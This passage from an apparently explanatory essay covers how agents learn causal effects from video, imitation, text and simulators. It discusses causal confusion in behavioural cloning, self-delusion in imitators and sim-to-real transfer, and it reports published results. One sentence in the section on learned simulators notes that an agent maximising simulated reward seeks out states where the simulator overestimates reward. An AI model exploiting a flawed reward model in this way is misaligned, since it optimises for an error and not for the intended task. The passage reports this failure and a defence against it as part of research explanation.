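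The natural-video model learned some latent actions that no robot could carry out, such as a person walking into the frame, which the researchers could transfer from one video to another. A latent action represents a change in the scene, and a given agent can cause only some of those changes. The variety of changes may also explain why codes from a fixed list struggled to represent natural video, while continuous ones worked well. Nikulin and colleagues also got better results without a fixed list, even on video without distractors. Lachapelle's theorem, which explains why fixed lists often work, assumes that the real actions also come from a fixed list.

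### What the labels add

A small amount of labelled data can be enough because matching commands to known moves takes far less information than learning what the moves do. Suppose a robot can move in four directions on a grid of 100 squares. Its complete transition table has 4 × 100 × 99 = 39,600 numbers. If the robot has already learned from video the four possible moves and their results on every square, it only has to match four commands to the four codes it uses for those moves. There are 24 ways to do that, and if the moves are reliable, one labelled example of each of three commands is enough to identify the right one. But if a code can mean "left" on one square and "right" on the next, the robot needs three examples on each square, or 300 in total. *Olaf-World* (2026) warns that methods trained on separate short clips don't ensure that codes keep their meaning from one environment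 to another, and tries to fix this by tying the codes to their visible effects over longer sequences.

As with the lever and the gripper, the effect of a robot's command depends on what physical input the command produces and how the world responds to that input. Video can provide evidence about the response. If videos show thousands of people pulling down handles and gates opening, a learner can find out what pulling a handle does without knowing anything about the people's muscles. But the videos don't include the robot's commands, so they give no evidence about what those commands produce, such as how often this gripper slips. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, therefore treats video and action-labelled recordings as complementary sources.

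The labelled recordings don't have to come from the learner. V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms in two laboratories, neither of which had contributed any data from those robots. The system could use other people's recordings because the Droid robots were the same make of arm, so the commands had the same meaning. This is direct evidence against the strong claim, even for an agent's own movements, where that claim looked most plausible.

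Sharing across different bodies is harder. Nikulin and colleagues trained on three of their simulated bodies and then used labelled data from the fourth. With distractors present, the result was no better than training from scratch to imitate the labelled data. They also cite a more encouraging case, LAPA, in which pretraining on videos of human hands produced a better robot policy than training on labelled robot data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still lists learning control from unlabelled video as an open problem.

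Action labels also don't remove confounding. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, notes that models that only learn to predict what they observe still face the gap between watching and acting. Suppose a camera films the reservoir operator's valve and the water level, but not the river. A latent action model would probably give "valve opens" its own code, and the forward model would correctly predict that a full reservoir follows nine times in ten. Adding her recorded actions would only reproduce the data in the original logbook, which fits both the valve model and the river model.

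## Learning by imitation

The reservoir operator's logbook doesn't show what her valve does, but a robot may still be able to do her job by copying her. If the robot opens the valve on a random half of all days, as often as she did, the reservoir will be full on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of days under the valve model, and also on 50% of days under the river model. Her record was 50% too, so under either model the robot does as well as she did without finding out whether the valve works.

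The robot has copied a policy. If its owner wanted the reservoir full every day, the robot would need to know what the valve does, and it could learn this from an expert's records only under the same conditions as from any other offline log. But some policies are ways of finding out what actions do, such as "press each button once, then keep using the one that worked". A robot that copied this policy could learn what buttons do even if they appear in no recording.

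The simplest form of imitation is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a model to predict the expert's action from the recorded observations. The model can perform much worse than the expert, even when the recordings include everything the expert responded to.

### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from the same recordings of a driver. Model A's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B's input is the same, except that the dashboard is covered. Both models predict the driver's actions well, but only model B drives well, because model A has learned to brake when the light is on.

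Suppose a driver brakes ten times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A model that brakes exactly when the light is on matches the driver in 980 frames, missing only the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. When the model drives, however, the light is off at the start and only the model's own braking could turn it on, so the model never brakes.

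In these recordings the driver is braking in 190 of the 200 frames where the light is on, so P(brake|light on) is 0.95. If a passenger switched the light on at random moments, the driver would brake no more often than usual, so P(brake|do(light on)) is 0.2. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) proposes that imitators should learn the second kind of probability, but leaves the method to future research.

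The pedestrian who made the driver brake is visible in the recording, unlike the river. But the light also predicts the driver's actions, and adding it as an input made the imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier study of simulated driving. A model that also saw the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation).

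They reproduced the problem by adding the previous action to the observations in five simulated tasks, three of them Atari games. The clones then needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones trained without it, or never did. In Pong, the clone given the previous action predicted actions in new recordings more accurately but scored lower in play, so testing it on more recordings would not have exposed the fault.

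Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any chosen subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset is right. For Pong, the network received a description of 30 numbers, which allows about a billion subsets, so the method assumes that each input helps or harms separately. It tests subsets either by running some of the policies and recording their total reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. In the two simplest tasks, running policies identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. In the Atari games, running policies helped but asking the expert didn't.

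Other researchers avoid new trials by giving the learner knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading input is the previous action, and its learner never needs the environment during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where the demonstrators were looking. Both approaches are consistent with the weak claim.

### When a model treats its own action as evidence

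A different failure occurs when the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. A model that learns from them will correctly predict that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

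Now the model has to choose a box itself. It is equally likely to pick either box, and it picks box 1. In its recordings, the prize was there whenever somebody opened box 1, so it predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The expert's choice revealed where the prize was. The model mistakenly treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, but an agent learns nothing new about hidden causes from its own choice.

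The error can grow as the model continues to act. In another example from the paper, a bandit has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert, who knows which is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Write θ for the best arm, a for the action and o for the payout. A model that imitates the expert without knowing θ updates its beliefs by

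P(θ|a,o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a|θ) · P(o|θ,a).

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, relative to any other arm, by three, because the best arm fails 25% of the time and the others 75%. But the model also treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, which multiplies those odds by six, because the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and any other arm 10%. Each failed pull of arm 3 therefore doubles the odds in its favor.

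| Pulls of arm 3, none of which paid out | Model's belief that arm 3 is best | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

The correction is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which removes the middle factor:

P(θ|do(a),o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o|θ,a).

The model still learns from the payout but no longer from its own choice. If it then picks its next action by predicting what the expert would do given these beliefs, it is doing a form of Thompson sampling. The uncorrected model settled on a wrong arm in two of three sample runs of 20 pulls each. In one of those two runs, it chose arm 3 for 19 of its 20 pulls and won five times. The corrected model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

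This correction requires information that θ exists and that it influenced the expert, which recordings of actions and payouts alone don't contain. Ortega and colleagues get around this by keeping the expert present during training. The model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done in its place, and training adjusts the model towards the expert's answer. The episode continues from the model's own action.

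This isn't possible with recordings alone, even unlimited ones. If the model opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would happen next. Switching to a recording that begins with the expert opening box 1 doesn't help, because every such recording comes from a day when the prize was in box 1. Ortega and colleagues left imitation from recordings with unknown hidden causes as an open problem.

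The argument has also been applied to language models, whose training text comes from people who knew things they didn't write down. When a mechanic writes that the fan belt is worn, the mechanic has usually looked at it. A model that generates the same sentence hasn't looked, but if it treats the sentence like any other text, it will continue as though somebody had. The effect is small when the rest of the text already reveals what the writer knew, and larger when the text is ambiguous and the model can't collect more information.

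### When copying is safe

When a demonstrator knows something the imitator can't observe, whether imitation still works depends on what that knowledge influences. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider learning to drive from drone footage of traffic. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver can see. In their extreme example, the right acceleration depends on the light, and the driver always gets it right, scoring 1. For any given positions and speeds, the imitator accelerates as often as the driver does, but it scores only 0.5 because it can't see the light and so can't tell when to accelerate.

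If the light had influenced the driver without making any difference to which action was best, the clone would have done as well as the driver. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test called the *π-backdoor criterion*:

1. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.
2. Erase the arrows that lead out of the action.
3. Look for a set Z of variables that the imitator can observe before acting, such that once Z is known, the remaining diagram leaves no connection between the action and the outcome.

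If such a set Z exists, an imitator that copies P(action|Z) will match the expert's results. If none exists, no policy computed from the recordings is guaranteed to match those results in every system that fits the diagram. Such a set always exists when the imitator observes everything the expert responded to. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) proves that a version of this condition for series of actions is necessary as well as sufficient.

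The reservoir fails the test because the river may directly influence both the valve and the reservoir. Copying the operator's frequency happened to work in the valve model and the river model, but other models that fit the same logbook would leave the robot's reservoir full on anywhere from 25% to 75% of days, by Manski's bounds.

Passing this test is separate from being able to identify the action's effect. In the box example, a robot could know the correct effect, that opening either box at random finds the prize half the time, and still be unable to match the expert. Conversely, an imitator that passes the test can match an expert even if the recordings never show the outcome and the effect therefore can't be computed from them.

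An imitator sometimes has to ignore an input to pass the test. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot in a windy maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the expert tends to turn right when the compass points east, because a gust causes both. An imitator that learns this rule turns into walls when the wind changes. To pass the test, the imitator must ignore the compass and use the robot's position, joint angles and speeds.

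Imitators that ignored the causal diagram almost never reached the goal. Cloning with the correct inputs achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71% in a large one, but only 31% when the robot was a humanoid. Small errors took the robot to places the expert had never visited, and it couldn't recover. The methods that Tagor and colleagues propose averaged 90%, but they also learn from the robot's own attempts, so their success doesn't show that demonstrations alone are enough for long tasks.

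### Copying somebody who experiments

None of these imitators copied a method of investigation. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model can learn by imitation how to experiment, as a student might by reading about past experiments.

Their formal argument starts with an expert who faces a new system in every recording, sets each variable once to see what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal. The experiments follow the same sequence each time, so a model can copy them in a system it has never seen and get the same results the expert would have had. Choosing the right action then requires only generalising from examples, which no causal theorem rules out.

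Ortega and colleagues' objection doesn't apply here, because the expert has no hidden knowledge. It plans from the results of its experiments, which are in the recording.

To test the argument, Lampinen and colleagues used systems of five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen causal links. In each episode the agent had five steps to set variables to 4 or −4 and see the results. It then received the name of one variable and had to make its value as high as possible. The agent learned only by copying an expert and never acted during training.

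The training systems came from 1,277 possible causal structures, and D didn't influence E in any of them, even indirectly. In the test systems, D strongly influenced E, and in the harder version D was the best variable to set. The network had separate inputs and separate actions for each variable, so what it learned about A and E didn't automatically apply to D and E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward.

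A simple rule might have done much of this, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of four baselines. One repeated whichever experiment had given the target its highest value. Another picked the experiment that had changed the target most, and reversed its sign if the target had gone down. The other two used correlations, one adjusting for the remaining variables and one not. The agent's choices matched the optimal ones more often than they matched those of any baseline.

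The rules can fail because each variable shrinks negative totals to a fifth of their size. Ignoring noise, suppose E responds to A with weight 1.5 and to B with weight 0.9. If the agent set A to −4 in the first experiment and B to 4 in the second, E would go to −1.2 and then to 3.6. Both rules based on experiments would choose B again. An agent that allowed for the shrinking would work out that setting A to 4 raises E to 6.

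In a further test, Lampinen and colleagues removed the agent's experiments from both training and testing. Agents that only watched the variables change on their own did much worse than agents that experimented, but better than agents with no first phase. This confirms that the agents needed interventions to learn each new system. It doesn't show that they had to carry out those interventions themselves, because no agent watched somebody else's experiments on the test system. Watching them might also have worked, since Lansdell's networks learned from marked flips of a light that they hadn't chosen.

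The agents also learned, when a cue marked which five of ten variables mattered, to experiment on only those five, even if that combination had never occurred in training. But they needed varied training examples. Agents trained on 428 structures instead of 1,277 did less well on new structures, and those trained on 195 did poorly.

### Experiments by a language model

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a text game. Choosing an object earns a reward if the object is unique in one particular property (colour, shape or texture), but the player isn't told which. To find out, the player can change a property of one object to make it unique and see whether choosing it earns a reward. In the last round, each of three objects is unique in a different property, and the player must choose the right one.

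The model, Chinchilla, received four complete games as examples. Only two of the three properties mattered in those games, while the test game depended on the third. Chinchilla generalised to the third property when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, but not when they included neither.

This is weaker evidence about experimenting than it may appear, because the example player always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so the model could copy a fixed order without judging which experiment would be informative. When the example player stopped experimenting once it had found the answer, results got worse, and they collapsed when texture was the new property. Texture came last in the order, so those examples never showed the player testing it. The researchers had also picked each set of examples as the best of ten, though they compared the sets using only the two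 familiar properties.

Chinchilla is an old model, but it is useful for this question because it was trained only to predict text. Developers now commonly train language models further on the results of their own outputs, so if a current model designs a good experiment, that doesn't show whether learning to predict text was enough.

Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that the range of possible experiments was narrow. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models that also learn by acting to develop more reliable strategies.

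### Text as a record of interventions

These results bear on a broader argument about language models. Lampinen and colleagues quote Judea Pearl's 2018 view that a system which only fits observed data stays at the level of seeing, whatever it optimises. They also cite Moritz Willig and colleagues, who argue that language models merely recite causal knowledge already in their training text.

They reply that passive data need not be observational. Like the technician's logbook, scientific articles and accounts of people debugging programs describe what someone changed and what happened next.

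Text can also give the reasons for an action. If the reservoir operator had written "opened the valve because the river was high", a reader could have adjusted for the river's height. Lampinen and colleagues tested something similar with agents in a visual version of their game. In training, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent couldn't tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each property, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

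Some gaps remain that more reading won't fill. People mostly write about actions they chose for reasons they don't give, and a reader can't always tell these accounts from reports of controlled trials. Some experiments have never been done, so there are no results to read. And human writing, like video, contains no record of what happens when the particular system learning from it issues a command. Pezzulo and colleagues' doubts about passive AI apply most directly to this last gap.

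In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue more broadly that useful human data are running out, and that a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what they know and will inherit their mistakes. For example, a system trained on the reasoning of an earlier century would explain the world with that century's physics, and would need to test its predictions to discover that they were wrong. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards from the environment instead of human judgements.

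New knowledge does require new data, and somebody has to collect them. But this supports only the weak claim that some agent must act, because a thousand robots can share one robot's results. An agent that only observes old experiments may also learn how to design new ones, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents did on a small scale.

The learner's own experience does have the practical advantage of revealing the learner's errors. The robot that drifted off course in the large maze needed to know how to get back, but the expert's recordings didn't show that because the expert never drifted. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive Atari players had the same problem. Someone else could supply the missing data, but they would first have to know where the learner tends to go wrong.

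### What an adaptable agent must have learned

An imitator that relies on the brake light fails as soon as the light stops tracking the driver's braking. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of such changes, a causal model of its surroundings can be recovered from those decisions.

The theorem covers *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing or reversing it. It also covers mixtures, in which each intervention happens with some probability. According to the theorem, for almost all decision tasks of the kind studied, the agent's best policies under all these mixtures determine both the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's success.

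The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent forecasts each day whether the reservoir will be full, scores a point when it is right, and knows what changes we make. We open the valve every day and also empty the reservoir on a random fraction q of days. If the reservoir would otherwise be full with probability p, it is now full with probability (1 − q)·p. The best forecast is "full" as long as this is above one half, so the agent switches at

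q = 1 − 0.5/p.

If the valve model is true, p is 0.9 and the agent switches when q reaches 0.44. If the river model is true, p is 0.5 and the agent switches as soon as q rises above 0. We can therefore infer from the forecasts what opening the valve does, even if the agent never reports it. An agent that forecast well under both arrangements must have had that information in some form.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If it can lose up to 0.02 points a day compared with the best forecast, it might switch slightly too early or too late, and our estimate of p in the valve model would be off by about 0.02. Richens and Everitt prove that when the agent's losses are small, such errors generally grow in proportion to them. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

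The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its surroundings, such as forecasting. It doesn't apply directly to tasks in which the decision can change them, such as opening a valve to fill a reservoir. A follow-up paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, addresses these tasks.

The theorem also doesn't show how the agent got its model. Richens and Everitt point out that ordinary training data often fit several causal structures, so an agent that adapts well must have obtained the missing information somehow. The forecaster could have tried the valve, read the technician's coin-toss records or started with a plan of the pipes. It could also have copied another forecaster that was right under all these changes, and we could then extract the same causal model from the copy.

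## Learning in simulation

A robot that can't practise on the reservoir itself could practise on a computer model of it. It can set the valve by coin toss every simulated morning, a million times if necessary, without wasting water. Nothing hidden influences its choices, so it correctly learns how often the simulated reservoir fills at each setting. But these are the simulator's probabilities, p_sim(s'|s,do(a)), and to control the real reservoir the robot needs the real ones, p(s'|s,do(a)).

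Suppose the river model is true, but the programmer believed the valve model and built the simulator from it. After a million simulated mornings with the valve open, the robot estimates the chance of a full reservoir at 0.9, with a standard error of 0.0003. The real chance is 0.5. More simulated mornings would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would still be about 0.4 too high.

Philosophers of science disagree about whether running a simulation counts as an experiment. Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, characterises an experiment as intervening on a system and observing its reaction, and argues that simulations aren't experiments. For the robot, it matters more that the system it intervenes on is a program, so the results are true of the reservoir only as far as the program responds to the valve as the reservoir does.

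### Where a simulator's responses come from

In many fields, the builders of a simulator start from accepted scientific theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) explains. For water flowing out through an opening, theory supplies

Q = C · A · √(2gh),

where Q is the flow, A is the area of the opening, h is the height of the water above it and g is the acceleration due to gravity. C depends on the shape of the opening and is about 0.6 for a plain sharp-edged hole. With an opening of 0.1 square metres and 5 metres of water above it, the flow is about 0.59 cubic metres per second, or 17,000 cubic metres in eight hours.

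The simulator can produce this figure for a valve that nobody has ever opened, but somebody had to find the 0.6 by letting water through openings of known size under a known depth and measuring how much came out. A physics simulator therefore stores the results of earlier interventions in a form that also covers untried cases. A robot that practises in a simulator benefits from other people's experiments, much as it would from reading the technician's logbook.

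Theory rarely covers everything a simulation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a simulation's results also depend on approximations, numerical methods and laborious calibration, and that people often turn to simulation because observations are sparse. The equation gives the flow through the valve, but whether the reservoir is full by evening also depends on leaks and on how much water flows in from the river. Someone building the simulation without measurements of these has to guess them.

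The alternative is to learn the simulator from data. Suppose a neural network learns to simulate the reservoir from the operator's original logbook, which leaves out the river. The simulated reservoir will fill on 90% of open-valve days and 10% of closed-valve days. A robot that practises there, tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to open the valve, will find an effect of 0.8, even if the real effect is 0. The coin keeps the robot's own choices unconfounded, but the network has already turned the operator's habits into a rule about the valve. Randomising inside the simulator can't remove that confounding, and the robot's simulated records contain no sign of it.

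Information theory gives the exact limit. Write M for the model that is true of the reservoir, D for the data that trained the simulator, and T for the trials the robot runs in it. If M can influence T only through D, then

I(M;T) ≤ I(M;D),

where I is the mutual information. The valve model and the river model predict the same logbook, so I(M;D) is 0. I(M;T) is therefore also 0, however many trials the robot runs.

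Practice in a learned simulator can still be very useful, because it turns what the model already contains into skill. Dreamer 4, the agent that obtained diamonds in Minecraft, became good at the game partly this way. But an agent that maximises simulated reward will also seek out situations where the simulator overestimates the reward. Keeping simulated runs short is one defence that Wang and colleagues describe. If a model gets one step in 20 wrong, a run of five steps is free of errors 77% of the time, and a run of 50 steps only 8% of the time. Short runs limit how much error builds up, but they don't help if confounding has already distorted the first step.

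### What it takes to close the gap

Suppose a robot has to slide a block along a table so that it stops in a marked zone. A block that leaves the gripper at speed v stops after a distance

d = v² / (2μg),

where μ measures the friction between block and table. The simulator contains this equation, but its builder doesn't know μ.

One solution is to fit the simulator to real trials, which engineers call calibration or system identification. If a real push at 1 metre per second sends the block 17 cm, μ is about 0.30. Anyone can make that push, but the trials have to vary the action. In the earlier example of the heated room, records of the running controller determined only a − 0.5b, so a simulator could fit them perfectly and still be badly wrong about what happens when somebody turns the unit off.

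A robot can learn some properties of an object just by looking at it. *ZeroBot* (2026) describes a system that builds a simulated object from images of the real one. The simulated shape has to be complete. When a method reconstructed only part of an object, the robot often bumped into the real object while trying a grasp that had worked in simulation. The simulated camera has to be realistic too. In *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025), grasping policies trained with random noise in their depth images did reasonably well in simulation but never succeeded on a real arm. A policy trained with a model of the sensor's noise succeeded in 97.5% of real tests, although these used easier starting positions than the simulated ones.

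*Domain randomisation* trains a policy without measuring μ. The simulator draws a new value from a range for every run, and the policy has to succeed across the whole range. If μ is between 0.2 and 0.4, a push at 2 metres per second sends the block between 51 and 102 cm, so this speed always works for a zone from 50 to 105 cm. The method needs no real trial, but the builder has to know that the true value lies within the range. On a slippery table with a μ of 0.1, the block would travel about 2 metres. Even within the range, no single speed works for every value if the zone runs only from 70 to 90 cm.

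A builder can also randomise the causal structure. If a robot whose goal is a full reservoir trains half the time in the valve model and half in the river model, it will learn to open the valve every day, because this helps under the valve model and does no harm under the river model. The robot then acts correctly in either case without finding out whether the valve works.

For the narrow zone, the robot can adapt after deployment. If the policy has a memory, training across many values of μ can teach it to start with a gentle push and use the result, much as Dasgupta and colleagues' agents learned to investigate new networks. If an object pushed at 1 metre per second stops after 17 cm, the robot needs to push it at about 2.17 metres per second to reach 80 cm. This requires a real trial at that table, by the robot or by someone whose results it can use, so it doesn't help when the first mistake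 is permanent.

### Robots that trained without real robot data

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, challenges the belief of many roboticists that a robot trained in simulation needs at least some real-world data to work in the real world. Scripted planners produced 1.7 million demonstrations in simulated homes, with random changes to the lighting, textures, cameras, friction, inertia and joint damping (a joint's resistance to motion). The researchers also added noise to the planners' commands so that the data would cover more situations. A network called MolmoBot learned to copy the planners without any data from a real robot.

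The researchers then tested it on a real arm in four settings at two institutions. It picked up and placed objects successfully in 79.2% of 120 trials. A leading openly available model, π0.5, managed 39.2% after learning from more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. Part of this difference comes from the network's design. A version that learned from the same kind of simulated data but used the design of π0.5's predecessor scored 46.5%, still slightly better than π0.5 with its later improvements.

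The results for doors were much weaker. A specialised version opened 77.7% of doors in simulation but succeeded in only two of nine real trials. Hardware faults interfered with the real trials. *MolmoB0T* covers only rigid and jointed objects because soft materials and tasks with complicated contact are hard to simulate accurately. It also says that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work.

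Other recent results vary widely. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot that had learned from 100 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded 43.3% of the time, close to the 46.7% it achieved with 100 real ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations it reached 66.7%, so simulation helped mainly by providing more data. *UniBYD* (2025) reports that success fell from over 95% in simulation to 62% on a real robot hand. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports 35% success with about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five policies averaged 25% on a real arm and the worst never succeeded.

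Simulated results can also mislead designers about which parts of a system matter. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over from a surgeon in holding a wound open with a retractor. After training only on simulated demonstrations, it grasped the retractor in 90% of 50 real trials and kept the wound open after the handover in 78%. The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time.

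| Part removed | Fall in simulated grasping success | Fall in real grasping success |
|---|---|---|
| Mask that marks the instrument in the image | 6 points | 68 points |
| Smoothing of the robot's motion | 8 points | 36 points |
| Stand-off distance before the grasp | 10 points | 22 points |

In simulation, the mask appeared to matter least of the three parts, but the order was reversed on the real robot, which grasped the retractor only 22% of the time without the mask.

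"No real robot data" also describes only the robot's own training. MolmoBot started from a model that had learned from large numbers of images and texts, and the physics engine relied on laws and measurements from earlier experiments. MolmoBot's success is therefore compatible with the weak claim. It is strong evidence against the strong claim, because the network didn't act while it was learning, even in the simulator, where the planners acted instead.

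### Testing a simulator against records

A *digital twin* is a simulator that predicts how a particular real process would respond to interventions. One way to test it is to compare its output with records of the process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Parker complained in 2008 that too much evaluation of simulations consists of little more than such comparisons.

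Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, explain how such comparisons go wrong. They call a twin *interventionally correct* if, for every starting condition and series of actions, its outputs have the same distribution as the outcomes that would really follow. If the river model is true, then in a correct twin the reservoir fills on half of the days when the robot opens the valve. In the logbook, it fills on 90% of open-valve days, so anyone comparing twins with the logbook would reject the correct twin and approve one based on the valve model.

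We can't certify a twin with more records of the same kind either, because such records, like the logbook, generally don't determine the effects of actions. The exceptions are when there is good reason to rule out hidden confounding, as in a randomised trial, and when the process has no randomness, so that the recorded history and the action completely determine the outcome and leave nothing for a hidden factor to influence.

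Records can, however, show that a twin is wrong. By Manski's bounds, the reservoir would be full on between 45% and 95% of days if the robot always opened the valve. A twin that predicts 30% must be wrong, whatever the river does, but the bounds can't rule out twins that predict 50% or 90%. If the operator had opened the valve on 99 days in 100, and the reservoir had been full on 90% of those days, the bounds would be 89.1% and 90.1%. A twin that predicted 93% would then be wrong, even though its prediction is close to the recorded 90%.

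The bounds are usually too wide to be useful for a long series of actions. If only 2% of patients received a series of treatments, the bounds on the average outcome cover 98% of the possible range. Cornish and colleagues narrow the bounds by selecting patients whose measurements stayed within chosen limits for as long as their treatment followed the series. If 60% of those patients received the whole series, the bounds cover 40% of the range. These narrower bounds apply to patients who would stay within the limits under the whole series, and they hold no matter how strong the hidden confounding is.

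The researchers used this method to compare the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, with the records of 11,677 patients with sepsis in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. Each hour's action was one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, so there were 390,625 possible series of actions over the study's four hours. The researchers used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses that would have to be true if Pulse were correct, then tested these using the remaining patients and 26,115 simulated runs.

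They refuted at least one hypothesis for each of ten physiological quantities, with at most a 5% chance of any false refutation. Pulse consistently underestimated skin temperature and blood chloride, and overestimated sodium and glucose. Using the narrower bounds, they refuted 24 of 94 hypotheses about chloride, compared with one of 46 using Manski's original bounds.

A developer can use these results to decide what to fix, and a doctor can use them to learn which outputs to distrust for similar patients. Most of the 1,442 hypotheses were not rejected, but Pulse could still be wrong about them, because the bounds may have been too wide to reveal an error. To find out, someone would have to randomise treatments or establish that the records include everything the doctors responded to.

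### Correcting a learned model with another simulator

New interventions can correct a learned simulator, and it makes sense to choose them based on the model's current mistakes. *OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that generates video from movement and camera commands. Such a model may fail to follow the command to look up while walking, for example, because this combination was rare in its training data.

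The method runs 32 Minecraft worlds in parallel. In each world, it tries eight randomly chosen actions from the same starting state, so the results differ because of the actions and not the scene. It measures how badly the model predicts each result, then selects one action, continues from its result and trains the model on what happens.

In a separate comparison, models trained on the actions with the largest error got both the movement and the camera direction right 40.4% of the time, compared with 48.6% for models trained on actions chosen at random. As with the noisy TV, a large error doesn't always mean that there is much to learn. Miao and colleagues instead choose harder actions in easy scenes and easier actions in hard ones. They also train the model to distinguish an action's true result from the most similar-looking result of a different action.

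| Training | Movement and camera both correct |
|---|---|
| Original model | 24.0% |
| With random actions | 35.6% |
| With selected actions | 39.3% |
| With selected actions and comparison of similar results | 42.5% |

Random actions produced more than half of the total improvement. Some of that gain may come from the model adapting to Minecraft's appearance, since the original model couldn't produce video in that style. Selecting the actions added 3.7 percentage points, and comparing similar results added another 3.2.

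All the corrections came from Minecraft, which is a simulator. The model also followed camera commands more accurately in scenes from outside the game, probably because turning a camera upwards has much the same effect everywhere. But the model can't learn from Minecraft how far a real cup slides. Miao and colleagues suggest that a robot arm could explore a simulated workspace in a similar way. Its model would then learn any errors in that simulator.

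### When the simulator is the real environment

If the goal is to predict Minecraft itself, corrections from Minecraft are what the model needs. Similarly, the rules of chess define what each move does to the board, so a program that follows them has p_sim(s'|s,do(a)) equal to p(s'|s,do(a)). DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, and what it learned in training about the effects of moves would apply equally in a tournament.

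An agent that edits a program and runs it in a test copy also sees the real effect of the edit, because the copy executes the same instructions. It can restore the copy after each trial, so even deleting every file does no lasting harm. Source code gives the rule for computing each variable from the others, as a structural causal model does, so an agent can sometimes work out the effect of a change by reading the code, without running it or relying on anyone's earlier interventions. This is consistent with the weak claim, which accepts causal assumptions in place of interventions, and here the assumptions are true by definition.

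But the simulator is exact only for what it contains. A test copy of a shop's database shows which records a command would delete, but not how customers would react. The same command might also behave differently on the live system if the copy has older data or no connection to the payment service. Similarly, a chess agent that has only played against itself knows what every move does to the board, but it may be quite wrong about how a human will reply, because the rules don't determine what a particular opponent will play.
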